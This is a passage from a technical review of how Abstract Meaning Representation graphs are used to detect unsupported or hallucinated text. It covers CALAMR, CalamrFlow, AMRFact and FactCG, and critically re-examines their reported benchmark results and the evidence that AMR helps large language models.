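The scores clearly separate the right summary from the wrong one, but this is an easy test. A summary of a different article is nearly all unsupported, and simple word overlap would probably separate the two as well. Even so, a third of the wrong summary's nodes had a partner. The errors that matter in practice affect one or two nodes of a summary that is otherwise on topic, and the study could not test for those because it had no human judgements of faithfulness. In the genuine summaries, 13% of nodes had no partner, which also suggests that a detector would raise many false alarms.

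Another test compared parsers' graphs with hand-made ones. The combined aligned portion's correlation with Smatch ranged from .23 to .68, depending on the parser and the collection, and its correlation with WLK, a simpler relative of WWLK, ranged from .31 to .69. Landes and Di Eugenio take this as evidence that the score is effective. JAMR, the oldest parser, always had the highest correlations, perhaps because its graphs vary more in quality and any two metrics can give the same bad graphs low scores. Agreement with Smatch is weak evidence for a detector, because Smatch itself tracks faithfulness poorly.

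They also report that the words corresponding to the aligned nodes overlap with the summary at an F1 of 68.8, compared with 51.3 for the best of three earlier summarisation systems. However, CALAMR was given the summary, while those systems had to determine what to include.

### Training a detector on the aligned graph

CalamrFlow, from May 2026, uses CALAMR's graphs and capacity formula and adds a trained classifier. In Landes and colleagues' tests, the generated text is usually an answer to a question, and the source is the passage that comes with the question.

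Each node has a vector of 771 numbers. The first 768 are an SBERT embedding of the node's text, and the other three record the node's type, whether it belongs to the source or the answer, and whether it is a concept. A graph neural network then updates the vectors in three rounds, each time combining a node's vector with those of its neighbours, including linked nodes in the other graph. In the earlier example, "dog" would receive information from the source's "dog", while the unlinked "garden" would at first receive information only from its own sentence. An attention layer combines all the node vectors into one, and a small classifier turns that into a probability that the answer is unsupported.

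CalamrFlow's node features don't include roles, and a standard network of this type ignores edge labels, so the difference between ARG0 and ARG1 can apparently affect the verdict only through the link capacities and the text embeddings. FactGraph, by contrast, gives every ARG0 and ARG1 its own node.

Each of the four datasets had its own model, with 70% of the items used for training, 15% for development and 15% for testing. The results are averages over five runs with different random seeds. The F1 scores in the table measure how well the detector finds unsupported answers. They combine the share of flagged answers that are unsupported with the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags.

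| Dataset | Test items | Unsupported | F1 | Accuracy | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, general questions | 2,988 | 51.5% | 94.8 | 94.9 | GPT-3.5: accuracy 76.8 |
| MedHallu, medical questions | 2,808 | 49.4% | 89.2 | 89.0 | GPT-4o: F1 87.7 |
| HDM-Bench, mixed answers and summaries | 104 | 76.0% | 85.0 | 74.6 | HDM-2: F1 73.6, accuracy 74.4 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical research questions | 124 | 38.7% | 71.0 | 75.6 | One person: accuracy 78.0 |

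(The paper lists test sets five times as large, apparently because it counts every item once per seed.)

Landes and colleagues describe these results as state of the art, but they copied the comparison figures from other papers. On MedHallu, CalamrFlow was trained on about 13,000 items from the same benchmark, while GPT-4o had no such training, so CalamrFlow's 1.5-point lead is weak evidence that the graphs help. The paper doesn't compare CalamrFlow with an ordinary text classifier trained on the same items, which would be a better test.

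### Answer length in HaluEval

The strongest result, on HaluEval, may have another explanation. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the question-answering part of *HaluEval* from 10,000 questions with known answers. They had ChatGPT write two wrong answers to each question by different methods, then pick the more plausible one. The GPT-3.5 figure of 76.8% is ChatGPT's accuracy on this part when it also received the relevant facts, so Landes and colleagues probably tested CalamrFlow on the same part.

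The right answers are often a word or two, such as "Conservative", and the instructions allowed wrong answers to have about five more words. This made the wrong answers noticeably longer. Friel and Sanyal (2023) found in *ChainPoll* that the wrong answers averaged 66 characters and the right ones 14. About 90% of the right answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the wrong ones.

These figures imply that a rule flagging every answer of 25 characters or more would be right about 92.5% of the time and have an F1 of about 93. The rule wouldn't need the source, the question or a parser. CalamrFlow's F1 of 94.8 is less than two points higher. Longer answers produce graphs with more nodes, so the neural network could easily have learned a similar rule.

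Friel and Sanyal left HaluEval out of their benchmark because success on such answers would not carry over to natural errors. Length is a wider problem, however. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors, and that wrong answers tended to be longer even when the model had not been asked to make mistakes. MedHallu also pairs true answers with hallucinated ones, so the same check would be worth running there before anyone relies on the 89.2.

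### The two small test sets

On HDM-Bench, CalamrFlow scores lower than a baseline that labels every item unsupported. Of the 104 test items, 79 are unsupported, so the baseline has a precision of 79/104, a recall of 100%, an F1 of 86.3 and an accuracy of 76.0%. CalamrFlow has an F1 of 85.0 and an accuracy of 74.6%. It flags 96.1% of the unsupported items, but the reported figures imply that it passes only two or three of the 25 supported ones.

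The paper reports an AUC of 53.4 out of 100 on HDM-Bench, which is close to guessing. Its AUCs on all four datasets are so close to balanced accuracy that the researchers probably computed them from yes-or-no verdicts. The method's 11-point lead in F1 over HDM-2, the detector published with the benchmark, therefore comes from flagging nearly everything. With only about 500 training items, the network may have just learned which label is more common.

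The PubMedQA results are more encouraging. Calling everything unsupported would give an F1 of 55.8, and calling everything supported would give an accuracy of 61.3%. CalamrFlow does better than both. Landes and colleagues also note that it beats a single human annotator on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, by 75.0 to 72.2. But the original task has three answers (yes, no and maybe), while CalamrFlow only chooses between supported and unsupported, which is easier. With 124 items, the accuracy also has a standard error of nearly four points.

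### Deleting and rewiring links

Landes and colleagues tested whether the network uses the links by altering the aligned graphs at test time. They either deleted a growing share of the links or kept the same number but moved them to other nodes. F1 fell as they deleted more links, and moving the links caused a smaller but consistent drop.

This is evidence that the verdict depends on the links. Deleting a link doesn't shorten an answer, so the network can't be relying on length alone. The drop from moving links shows that their position matters as well as their number.

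It doesn't show that a detector needs links to perform this well. A network trained on intact graphs will often do worse on damaged ones simply because they are unfamiliar, even if it could have learned to manage without the missing parts. Training a network without any links and measuring how much worse it does would test this. The paper's second set of tests, ablations described as "controlled graph reconstruction", comes closer to this. In those tests, performance went up and down as the researchers changed more of the structure, with no steady decline. They suggest that some of the rebuilt graphs partly compensate for the missing links. The same pattern would also be expected if much of the information were in the nodes.

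The nodes certainly contain a lot of information, since every concept has an SBERT embedding and the graphs include sentence nodes, whose text is the whole sentence. A classifier that only averaged these embeddings might do well, especially if the wrong answers have a recognisable style. The researchers reply that the distances between aligned nodes separate right answers from wrong ones only inside the trained network, which rules out a simple threshold on similarity. But any successful classifier will separate them in its later layers, whatever features it uses.

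They also argue that the aligned graph makes the detector auditable, since a user can look for missing or misplaced links. Users can inspect the links, but the classifier gives one verdict for the whole answer, and none of the tests measures whether weak links coincide with the unsupported words.

### Tracing discharge summaries to hospital notes

At the end of a hospital stay, doctors write a discharge summary describing the patient's illness and treatment. They draw on earlier notes, which can number more than a thousand, so a tool that traced each statement to its source would be useful. In *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization*, Landes, Rao and colleagues (2025) used CALAMR to build a system that writes these summaries by copying sentences from the notes.

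CALAMR first aligns the notes of past patients with the discharge summaries their doctors wrote. For each sentence in the notes, a program adds up the flow to each summary sentence and picks the summary sentence with the highest total, if that total exceeds a minimum. The note sentence gets the label of the section where its match appears, such as "Hospital course". Sentences without a match get the label "no-section". A neural network learns to predict these labels from the text. For a new patient, it assigns each note sentence to a section or discards it, and the system copies the remaining sentences word for word.

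The researchers aligned 3,520 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records, and 494 from the University of Illinois hospital, UI Health. In MIMIC-III, an average of 482 of the 819 nodes in a doctor's summary found a counterpart in the notes, or 59%. At UI Health, 632 of 768 did, or 82%. A detector that treated unaligned nodes as unsupported would therefore flag about 40% of the nodes in doctors' own MIMIC-III summaries. Some of that content may be missing from the notes, because the collection leaves out notes from other departments and because doctors also write from memory. The rest would be alignment failures, but the figures don't show how much is due to each.

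The label predictor has an accuracy of 89.5% on MIMIC-III, but always predicting "no-section" would be right 85.6% of the time, since 7,709 of the 9,007 test sentences have that label. Macro-F1, which gives every section equal weight, is only 20.4.

A clinical informatics fellow and a medical student rated the generated summaries from 1 to 5.

| Question | MIMIC-III, 133 summaries | UI Health, 5 summaries |
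|---|---|---|
| Is the content correct? | 5 | 5 |
| Is it readable? | 3.05 | 2.4 |
| Is it complete? | 1 | 1.6 |
| Is it in the right sections? | 1 | 1.6 |
| Do you prefer it? | 1 | 1 |

The perfect correctness score is expected because the sentences are copied, and any other way of choosing them would probably give the same score. Completeness has the lowest possible score on MIMIC-III. In the published UI Health example, the physical examination section also contains laboratory results and the patient's medical history.

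*Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results and puts more emphasis on tracing. Tracing the generated summaries is trivial because the system records where it copied each sentence from. Tracing what a doctor or a language model has written in new words is harder, and depends on whether CALAMR's matches are right. The researchers did not check the matches by hand. In their illustration, CALAMR matches the note "Pre-cardiac catheterization assessment" to a summary sentence saying that the patient has coronary artery disease and has had bypass surgery. Both concern the heart, but the note doesn't establish that the patient had any surgery.

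The 2026 paper also describes a small check of AMR parsers on medical text. Clinical reviewers examined nine graphs from each of two parsers that the team had trained on biomedical AMR data, and judged the graphs not good enough. A parser developed for clinical notes did much better, so the team used it. Many hospital stays still had too many notes to align on the available hardware.

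## Using AMR to create training errors for text classifiers

AMRFact uses AMR graphs only to prepare training data, whereas Smatch, FactGraph and CALAMR need them every time they check a new text. Qiu and colleagues, who first posted the method in 2023, parse a faithful summary sentence, edit its graph to change the meaning, and have a second model write a sentence from the edited graph. They then train an ordinary text classifier to tell the original sentences from the altered ones, given the article. The classifier checks a new summary by reading only the summary and the article, so parsing mistakes can spoil training examples but can't distort the comparison with the source.

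Earlier detectors were also trained on artificial errors. FactCC was trained on sentences in which a program had swapped names and other details, which often made the text clumsy. FalseSum was trained on summaries in which a language model had filled in blanked-out words. These summaries read better, but nobody could be sure what kinds of error they contained. When Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo classify 1,000 of them, it found only five with a wrong link between events.

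The researcher chooses which error to put in the graph, and the text generator adjusts the grammar to fit. In a sample of 200 summaries, GPT-4 Turbo rated the coherence of AMRFact's altered sentences at an average of 3.01 out of 5, compared with 2.24 for FactCC's, so AMRFact's are better but still not very coherent.

### Five ways to break a summary

The paper's example comes from a CNN article about the tennis players Martina Hingis and Anna Kournikova, who were about to team up again at Wimbledon. The article mentions that Hingis received a two-year suspension in 2007 for testing positive for cocaine at the tournament. According to the reference summary, she "has ended a two-year ban" after that test. Slightly simplified, the summary's graph is:

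```
(e / end-01
   :ARG0 (p / person :name "Hingis")
   :ARG1 (b / ban-01
            :ARG2 p
            :duration "2 years")
   :time (a / after
            :op1 (t / test-01
                    :ARG1 p
                    :ARG2 (o / positive)
                    :ARG3 (c / cocaine)
                    :time (g / game
                             :name "Wimbledon"
                             :time (d / date-entity :year 2007)))))
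```

Each type of error changes a different part of a graph.

| Error | Change in the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The root changes from ending to beginning | Hingis began a ban |
| Entity | The name "Hingis" becomes "Kournikova" | Kournikova got the ban |
| Circumstance | The year changes from 2007 to 2014 | The positive test was in 2014 |
| Discourse link | "After" becomes "before" | The ban came before the test |
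| Out of article | In another sentence, "Wimbledon" becomes "All England Club" | The pair will play at "this year's All England Club" |

The program has other ways to make most of these errors. For a predicate error, it can add or remove a :polarity edge, or replace a concept with its opposite from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations between words. For an entity error, it can swap the ARG0 and ARG1 of a randomly chosen verb, or replace a name or number with another from the same article. For a circumstance error, it can strengthen a modal verb, such as by changing a permission to an obligation. For a discourse link error, it can reverse cause and effect. For an out-of-article error, it replaces a name, time or place with a word that appears nowhere in the article.

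Another of the paper's edits deletes the "considered" node from the Mueller sentence, so that Trump "will fire" him. Smatch precision misses such omissions, but a text classifier can learn from this one as easily as from any other example.

But changing a faithful summary doesn't always make it unfaithful. The paper's example of a predicate error says that Hingis began a two-year ban after her positive test. The article supports this claim, so the example is a faithful sentence labeled unfaithful. The last example is also doubtful, because Wimbledon takes place at the All England Club, so the sentence is true but oddly worded.

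### Discarding bad examples

Qiu and colleagues noticed that some edits left the meaning intact and others produced sentences that had little to do with the article. Their filter keeps an altered summary only if it meets two conditions:

```
entailment(original summary, altered summary) < 0.9
BARTScore(article, altered summary)           > −1.8
```

For the first condition, a version of RoBERTa trained on MNLI estimates the probability that the original summary implies the altered one. A high probability suggests that the edit changed nothing important. The limit is lenient, since an altered summary still counts as an error when this probability is 85%.

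BARTScore is the average log-probability that a summarisation model assigns to each piece of a text, given the article. A score of −1.8 means a typical probability of e^−1.8, or about 17%, per piece. Requiring a minimum score removes sentences that stray so far from the article that a classifier could reject them without learning much.

Neither condition tests whether the article supports the altered summary. "Hingis began a ban" should easily pass the first condition, because ending a ban does not imply beginning one. The second condition, if anything, favours sentences that fit the article, including those that happen to be faithful.

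Before filtering, there were 283,140 examples, half of them original summaries and half altered ones. Filtering left 13,834 examples for training and 2,000 for validation, with the same even split. About 7,900 of the 141,570 altered summaries (6%) therefore remained. Predicate and entity errors each make up about a third of these, out-of-article errors 16%, circumstance errors 11% and discourse link errors 4%.

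The classifier is a large RoBERTa model already trained on MNLI for entailment. Its faithful examples are human-written sentences, while every unfaithful one was generated from an edited AMR graph of a parsed sentence. AMR omits details such as tense, which the generator can get wrong, so the classifier could partly learn to recognise generated text rather than unfaithful content. Parsing the faithful sentences too, and regenerating them from their unedited graphs, would remove this clue.

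### Results on AggreFact-FtSota

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine collections of human judgements into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that produced them. They suspected that new detectors were mostly getting better at catching the obvious errors of outdated summarisers. On CNN/DM, balanced accuracy was indeed about ten points lower for the newest group than for the oldest. The newest group, AggreFact-FtSota, contains summaries from fine-tuned models such as BART and T5. Its test set has 559 summaries from CNN/DM and 558 from XSum.

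The table gives the balanced accuracy and 95% confidence intervals that Qiu and colleagues report. QuestEval, like QAFactEval, relies on question answering, and G-Eval prompts GPT-4 Turbo to grade the summary.

| System | CNN/DM | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRFact | 72.3 ± 2.5 | 64.1 ± 1.8 | 68.2 |
| G-Eval | 69.9 ± 3.5 | 65.8 ± 1.9 | 67.9 |
| QAFactEval | 67.8 ± 4.1 | 63.9 ± 2.4 | 65.9 |
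| QuestEval | 70.2 ± 3.2 | 59.5 ± 2.7 | 64.9 |
| DAE, trained on artificial errors | 65.0 ± 3.5 | 62.3 ± 1.9 | 63.7 |
| SummaC-Conv | 61.0 ± 3.9 | 65.0 ± 2.2 | 63.0 |
| FactCC, retrained | 57.6 ± 3.9 | 57.2 ± 1.7 | 57.4 |
| FalseSum, retrained | 50.5 ± 3.3 | 54.7 ± 1.9 | 52.6 |

AMRFact has the highest average, but its interval overlaps with those of the next-best methods. It leads QAFactEval, the best earlier method that isn't a language model judge, by 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points if the two systems' sampling errors are independent. A paired comparison on the same summaries might be more precise. AMRFact leads G-Eval by only 0.3 points.

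The paper describes AMRFact as tying with the highest score on XSum, but its own table shows two systems with higher scores. AMRFact's training errors all come from CNN/DM summaries, and Goyal and Durrett had already found that simple artificial errors don't resemble the real ones on XSum.

The choice of competitors also makes AMRFact look better. Qiu and colleagues used the version of DAE trained on artificial errors, which is a fair match for a method that learns without human labels. Tang and colleagues had tested the version trained on human labels, which scored 65.4 on CNN/DM and 70.2 on XSum. Its average of 67.8 means that a detector from 2021 was already within half a point of AMRFact.

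The systems may also differ in how their cut-offs were set. AMRFact has separate cut-offs for CNN/DM and XSum, while eight of the comparison scores in its paper are identical to those that Tang and colleagues describe as using one cut-off per metric. Tang and colleagues warn that a single cut-off is hard to get right because scores are lower on XSum. When they allowed a separate cut-off for each of the smaller collections in the benchmark, SummaC-Conv reached 70.3 and 67.0, slightly above AMRFact on average. SummaC-Conv was allowed more cut-offs than AMRFact in that test, but the result shows that cut-offs alone can change a system's score by more than the gaps at the top of the table.

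Other methods soon did better. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to split a summary into small facts, checks each one with an entailment model and takes the lowest score as the summary's score. It averaged 71.0 on the same test without using AMR.

### Graph edits or filtering?

AMRFact differs from FactCC in both its errors and its filter. To separate the effects of these two differences, Qiu and colleagues trained the same kind of RoBERTa classifier on each dataset, with and without filtering.

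| Training data | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 57.4 | 65.8 | 8.4 |
| FalseSum | 52.6 | 56.0 | 3.4 |
| AMRFact | 61.1 | 68.2 | 7.1 |

Most of the improvement over FactCC comes from the filter, which does not involve AMR. A classifier trained on FactCC's crude word swaps does as well as QAFactEval once the swaps are filtered. Replacing the swaps with AMR edits adds another 2.4 points, nearly all of it on CNN/DM, while the difference on XSum is 0.3.

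Even the 2.4-point gap may overstate the benefit of the graphs. Qiu and colleagues chose the limits of 0.9 and −1.8 to give the best balanced accuracy on the benchmark's validation split, then applied the same limits to the other two datasets. Limits tuned for FactCC's data might have narrowed the gap. The tuning also means that AMRFact used human labels, though only to set the filter and the cut-offs. This fits the training data to the kinds of summariser and annotator that appear in the test, although it doesn't leak the test answers.

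There is an earlier comparison from dialogue. Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *DEAM*, used the same recipe to train a classifier that rates whether a conversation is coherent. Their program edits the graphs of human conversations in four ways:

- It makes a speaker contradict an earlier statement.
- It mixes up who or what a pronoun refers to.
- It replaces concepts with irrelevant ones from elsewhere in the conversation.
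- It deletes questions and details, so that the speakers seem less engaged.

Ghazarian and colleagues compared these edits with older methods, such as shuffling the turns or inserting a line from another conversation, using the same human conversations and the same RoBERTa model. On a set of 125 conversations, the Spearman correlation with human coherence ratings was .47 with AMR edits and .29 to .32 with the older methods. On a larger set of 2,200, it was .19 compared with .14 or .15.

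This is decent evidence that graph edits work better than crude text edits, but not that they work better than careful ones, such as asking a language model to introduce a specific error. DEAM's training data has the same weakness as AMRFact's, since only the incoherent conversations pass through a graph. Ghazarian and colleagues found that this process often lost verb tenses and passives.

### What the classifier misses

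Qiu and colleagues also retrained AMRFact five times, leaving out one type of error each time.

| Error type left out | Share of altered summaries | Average balanced accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 34% | 66.5 | 1.7 |
| Predicate | 36% | 66.0 | 2.2 |
| Circumstance | 11% | 64.9 | 3.3 |
| Out of article | 16% | 64.6 | 3.6 |
| Discourse link | 4% | 63.4 | 4.8 |

Discourse link errors are the rarest type, but leaving them out of the training data seems to reduce the classifier's accuracy most. On CNN/DM, balanced accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Qiu and colleagues conclude that current models often struggle with discourse links, but these errors seem too rare to explain such a large drop. If the classifier passed as many faithful summaries as before, it must have missed an extra 14.6% of the unfaithful ones. Yet Tang and colleagues left discourse errors out of their error analysis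 because they are uncommon and absent from most of the collections. Fewer than 300 training examples had this error, so much of the drop may be ordinary variation between training runs.

The researchers then read 50 summaries that the benchmark labeled unfaithful but AMRFact had passed. The label was wrong for 15 of them. Another 14 contained details from outside the article, and eight of those details were true. One summary correctly calls the rugby player Martyn Williams a former Wales captain, but the article only mentions that he played 100 times for Wales. Qiu and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa relied on what it had learned before this training, and suggest adding training examples with details that are true but missing from the source.

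Wrong labels are a wider problem for this benchmark. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, rechecked items from 14 benchmarks where a language model disagreed with the label and gave a convincing reason. In their CNN/DM sample from AggreFact, the number of items labelled unfaithful fell from 47 to 21, partly because they set aside 12 of the sample's items as ambiguous. In the XSum sample, it fell only from 50 to 49. AMRFact's clearest success is on CNN/DM, where the labels look less reliable than in XSum.

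### Later ways of making errors

Newer training sets contain errors created without AMR, and the simplest way to create them is to ask a language model. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to replace one sentence of a summary with a plausible one containing a made-up detail. This takes one instruction and no parser, but the instruction covers only what AMRFact calls out-of-article errors.

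Another approach is to change the document instead of the claim. In one of the two methods behind *MiniCheck* (2024), GPT-4 writes a document in which each fact of a claim follows only from two sentences together. It then writes another version without one of the two, so that the document no longer supports the claim. *MiniCheck* also tests a simpler method, closer to AMRFact's, that adds errors to summary sentences. A model trained on those examples did worse than chance on the two-sentence problems. The test favours MiniCheck's own kind of data, but the result suggests that training on altered summaries teaches a classifier little about combining evidence.

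The closest successor to AMRFact is the detector in *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose training errors are also built from graphs. GPT-4o extracts pairs of related entities from a document and describes each relation in a short sentence. Unlike AMR graphs, these graphs have no numbered senses or fixed roles. A program picks a chain of three or four linked relations, and GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the whole chain. GPT-4o then removes one of those relations from the document. The same claim is paired with both the original and the edited document, so a classifier can't use the claim's style to tell whether it is supported, as it might with AMRFact's data. The researchers also made training examples from existing question-answering data.

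The best version of FactCG had a balanced accuracy of 73.8 on AggreFact's CNN/DM summaries and 74.6 on its XSum summaries, with a cut-off tuned for each. AMRFact scored 72.3 and 64.1, although the two studies may not have used exactly the same items. Across 11 datasets, FactCG averaged 77.2, against 75.9 for GPT-4o. When Lei and colleagues trained their three versions without the graph-based examples, the averages fell by 1.3 to 3.1 points. They ran each experiment only once, so the smaller of these differences could be due to chance.

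## What AMR adds to large language models

A parser works from the sentence alone, so an AMR graph can't contain information that the sentence lacks, but it might make the information easier to use. *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to writing numbers as digits, since "388+12" means the same as "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve" but is easier to add. However, language models are trained on huge amounts of ordinary text and very little AMR, so they may process the sentence more easily than the graph.

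### Graphs in the prompt

Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 each text with its AMR graph and told it that it could refer to the graph. For five tasks, they compared the results with those GPT-4 got from the text alone. The last two columns show how often the graph improved or worsened an individual answer.

| Task | Score, text only | Change with AMR | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
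| Recognising paraphrases | 78.25 | −3.04 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Translating into German | 27.52 | −0.83 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Classifying logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Extracting biomedical events | 39.65 | −3.87 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Writing database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Adding AMR graphs changed more than a third of GPT-4's answers on the paraphrase test, more often for the worse. The test should have suited AMR because its sentence pairs, taken from PAWS, share most of their words but often arrange them differently, so the model has to notice who did what to whom. Adding graphs only where they help would be difficult, because the best classifier that Jin and colleagues trained to predict those cases had an F1 score of 34, compared with 16 for random guessing.

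Idioms are one known reason that adding AMR can hurt a language model's performance. The graph of "Her swan song disappointed her fans" closely resembles that of "Her bird song disappointed her fans", even though "swan song" means a final performance. Adding AMR lowered GPT-4's score by 6.6 and 8.8 points on two sets of paraphrases containing slang.

The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the graphs step by step for 50 PAWS pairs. It listed their similarities and differences with an F1 score of 97%, but its final verdict was consistent with that list only 80% of the time. GPT-4 could read the graphs but had trouble deciding which differences mattered. Smatch also doesn't distinguish unmatched triples that matter from those that don't. GPT-4o had a similar problem in the study by Min and colleagues.

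*Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* found a more encouraging result with small open models. The models summarised chat dialogues with and without AMR graphs. Each summary's score is the similarity between its embedding and that of a human-written summary.

| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Text only | Text and AMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 66 | 76 |
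| Llama 3.1 8B | Three | 78 | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 76 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B | Three | 80 | 77 |
| Phi-3 mini | None | 71 | 70 |
| Phi-3 mini | Three | 72 | 70 |

The ten-point gain for Llama 3.1 nearly disappears when the prompt includes three worked examples. The graphs may have helped mostly by steering the model towards the expected kind of summary, and examples do that better. A summary can also resemble a human one and still contain an invented detail.

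The same study reports that graphs improved Phi-3's entailment judgements on SNLI when the prompt had no worked examples. This claim is based on macro-F1, which rose from 27 to 39, but accuracy fell from 77% to 67%. A model that is right 77% of the time on three labels should have a macro-F1 far above 27, unless it often gave answers outside those labels and the scoring program counted them as extra classes. With worked examples, text alone was best on both measures.

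### Gains from fine-tuning

Models might need training to use the graphs. In *SR-LLM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to help them, the first of which needs no training. A program turns each triple into a stilted sentence, such as "person is the doer of the action view", and a language model rewrites it as natural English, such as "One person saw something". Adding these descriptions to the prompt helped Llama 3.1 8B on all ten tasks in the study, but the stronger GPT-4o mini on only four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit more from structure.

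The second remedy was to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on all ten tasks at once, with a structured representation attached to half of the examples. Providing the structure at test time raised the F1 score on PAWS from 68.7 to 81.0, the 12-point gain that the paper emphasises. The gain on SNLI was larger, from 36.5 to 54.9. These figures are averages across three kinds of structure: AMR, grammatical trees and first-order logic.

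Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce these gains and could not. The code isn't public, so they rebuilt the experiment from the original paper's description. They left out the logical fallacy task because Zhang and colleagues had generated its training data with unpublished prompts. They added a second model, Qwen3-8B, chose the learning rate separately for each condition, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

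The table compares the two studies' results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on all the tasks together. The text-only columns show results from models trained only on text.

| Task | Zhang, text only | Zhang, with structure | Nguyen, text only | Nguyen, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| WiC (word senses) | 67.0 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
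| SST-2 (sentiment) | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 76.5 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| CoNLL2003 (names) | 75.8 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| SPIDER (database queries) | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| PubMed45 (biomedical events) | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| WMT16 (translation) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |

The score of 35.5 on SNLI is the clearest sign that something went wrong in the earlier study. SNLI has three labels, so guessing would score about 33. Nguyen and colleagues point out that even BERT, a much older and smaller model, reaches about 91% accuracy. Their own text-only model beat the earlier study's structure-augmented model on seven of the nine tasks. They blame a faulty experimental set-up. Nobody can identify the fault without the code, but almost any extra input could help a model that has barely learned a task.

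Nguyen and colleagues trained each model both on all the tasks together and on each task separately, which gives 36 comparisons between text alone and text with AMR. Only two differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level. AMR helped Llama on SPIDER and hurt Qwen on SNLI. Some of the published p-values don't match the published averages and spreads. Calculating from those averages and spreads would also make a gain for Qwen on SPIDER and a loss on AGNews significant, but the effects would still go in both directions. On PAWS and SNLI, the tasks closest to checking support, AMR changed the scores by between −1.2 and +0.4 points.

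Unfamiliarity with the notation doesn't explain the result either. The researchers also tried training the models to turn AMR graphs into sentences first. The models learned to do this almost as well as the best specialised system, but the extra training brought no consistent improvement.

### Longer texts and other ways to add the graph

Scores above 90 leave little room for improvement, so Nguyen and colleagues added four harder tasks with inputs of several sentences. They placed each sentence's graph directly after the sentence. The table gives the results for models trained on one task at a time.

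| Task | Llama, text only | Llama, with AMR | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMS (who or what took part in an event) | 49.4 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| LogiQA (logical reading comprehension) | 55.7 | 57.2 | 70.9 | 69.9 |
| ANLI (difficult entailment) | 87.7 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| CNN/DM (summaries, ROUGE-L) | 31.0 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 30.7 |

The largest gain from AMR was 1.5 points, for Llama on LogiQA, but AMR lowered that score by 1.3 points when the model was trained on all four tasks together. On ANLI, AMR slightly lowered the score for both models under both kinds of training.

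Encoding the graphs with separate neural networks instead of writing them out as text also gave no consistent benefit. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, did better with AMR in nine comparisons and worse in nine, although these came from single runs.

The study doesn't measure how much parser mistakes contributed. Zhang and colleagues found that flawed graphs lowered GPT-4o mini's PAWS score by 3.1 points, while corrected ones raised it by 1.3. But Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between hand-made and parsed graphs in a test of only 131 sentences. Better parsing might therefore reduce the harm, but there is little evidence that it would bring a large benefit.

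### A probe for relational knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the models already extract from the text any relations the graph shows. To test this, they took 178 sentences from PAWS and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe each sentence's AMR graph in plain English. One description consists of short, separate statements that the sentence is about an NBA season, that the season was the league's 30th and that it took place in 1975–76.

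They then measured how well the models could predict these descriptions. The measure is perplexity:

```
perplexity = exp( −average of log p(piece i | prompt and earlier pieces) )
```

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words or parts of words. If the graph supplies relations that the model hasn't found in the text, adding the graph to the prompt should lower the perplexity.

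A graph might also lower it for other reasons, for example by making short, literal statements seem more likely. The researchers therefore included a control that gave the model the sentence and a list of the graph's node labels, but no edges.

| Model | Sentence only | Sentence and full graph | Sentence and node labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Llama, trained on PAWS text | 3.58 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
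| Qwen, no extra training | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |
| Qwen, trained on PAWS text | 5.10 | 4.47 | 4.55 |

For Llama without extra training, the list of labels accounts for about 90% of the improvement. The edges, which show who did what to whom, add very little. This supports the researchers' explanation, though the full graph still did slightly better than the list in six of the eight model versions they tested.

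The probe may also underestimate the effect of the edges. Only a few words in a description depend on them, such as the name of the person who did something, and averaging over every word dilutes any effect on those few. A more sensitive test would compare the probability of a correct description with that of the same description with the roles swapped.

### A graph outside the model

In all these experiments, the model that answers the question receives the graph. A detector can instead use a separate program to compare the source's graph with the graph of text that a model has already written. None of these studies tests this approach.

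A language model can correctly identify who did what to whom and still write or accept an unsupported sentence. An external check could therefore be useful even if it were less accurate than the model, as long as it made different mistakes. In AMR4NLI, for example, averaging BERT's prediction with a graph score worked better than BERT alone. It isn't known whether this would hold for a current model, and the metric fusion study found almost no gain from combining metrics on dialogue summaries.

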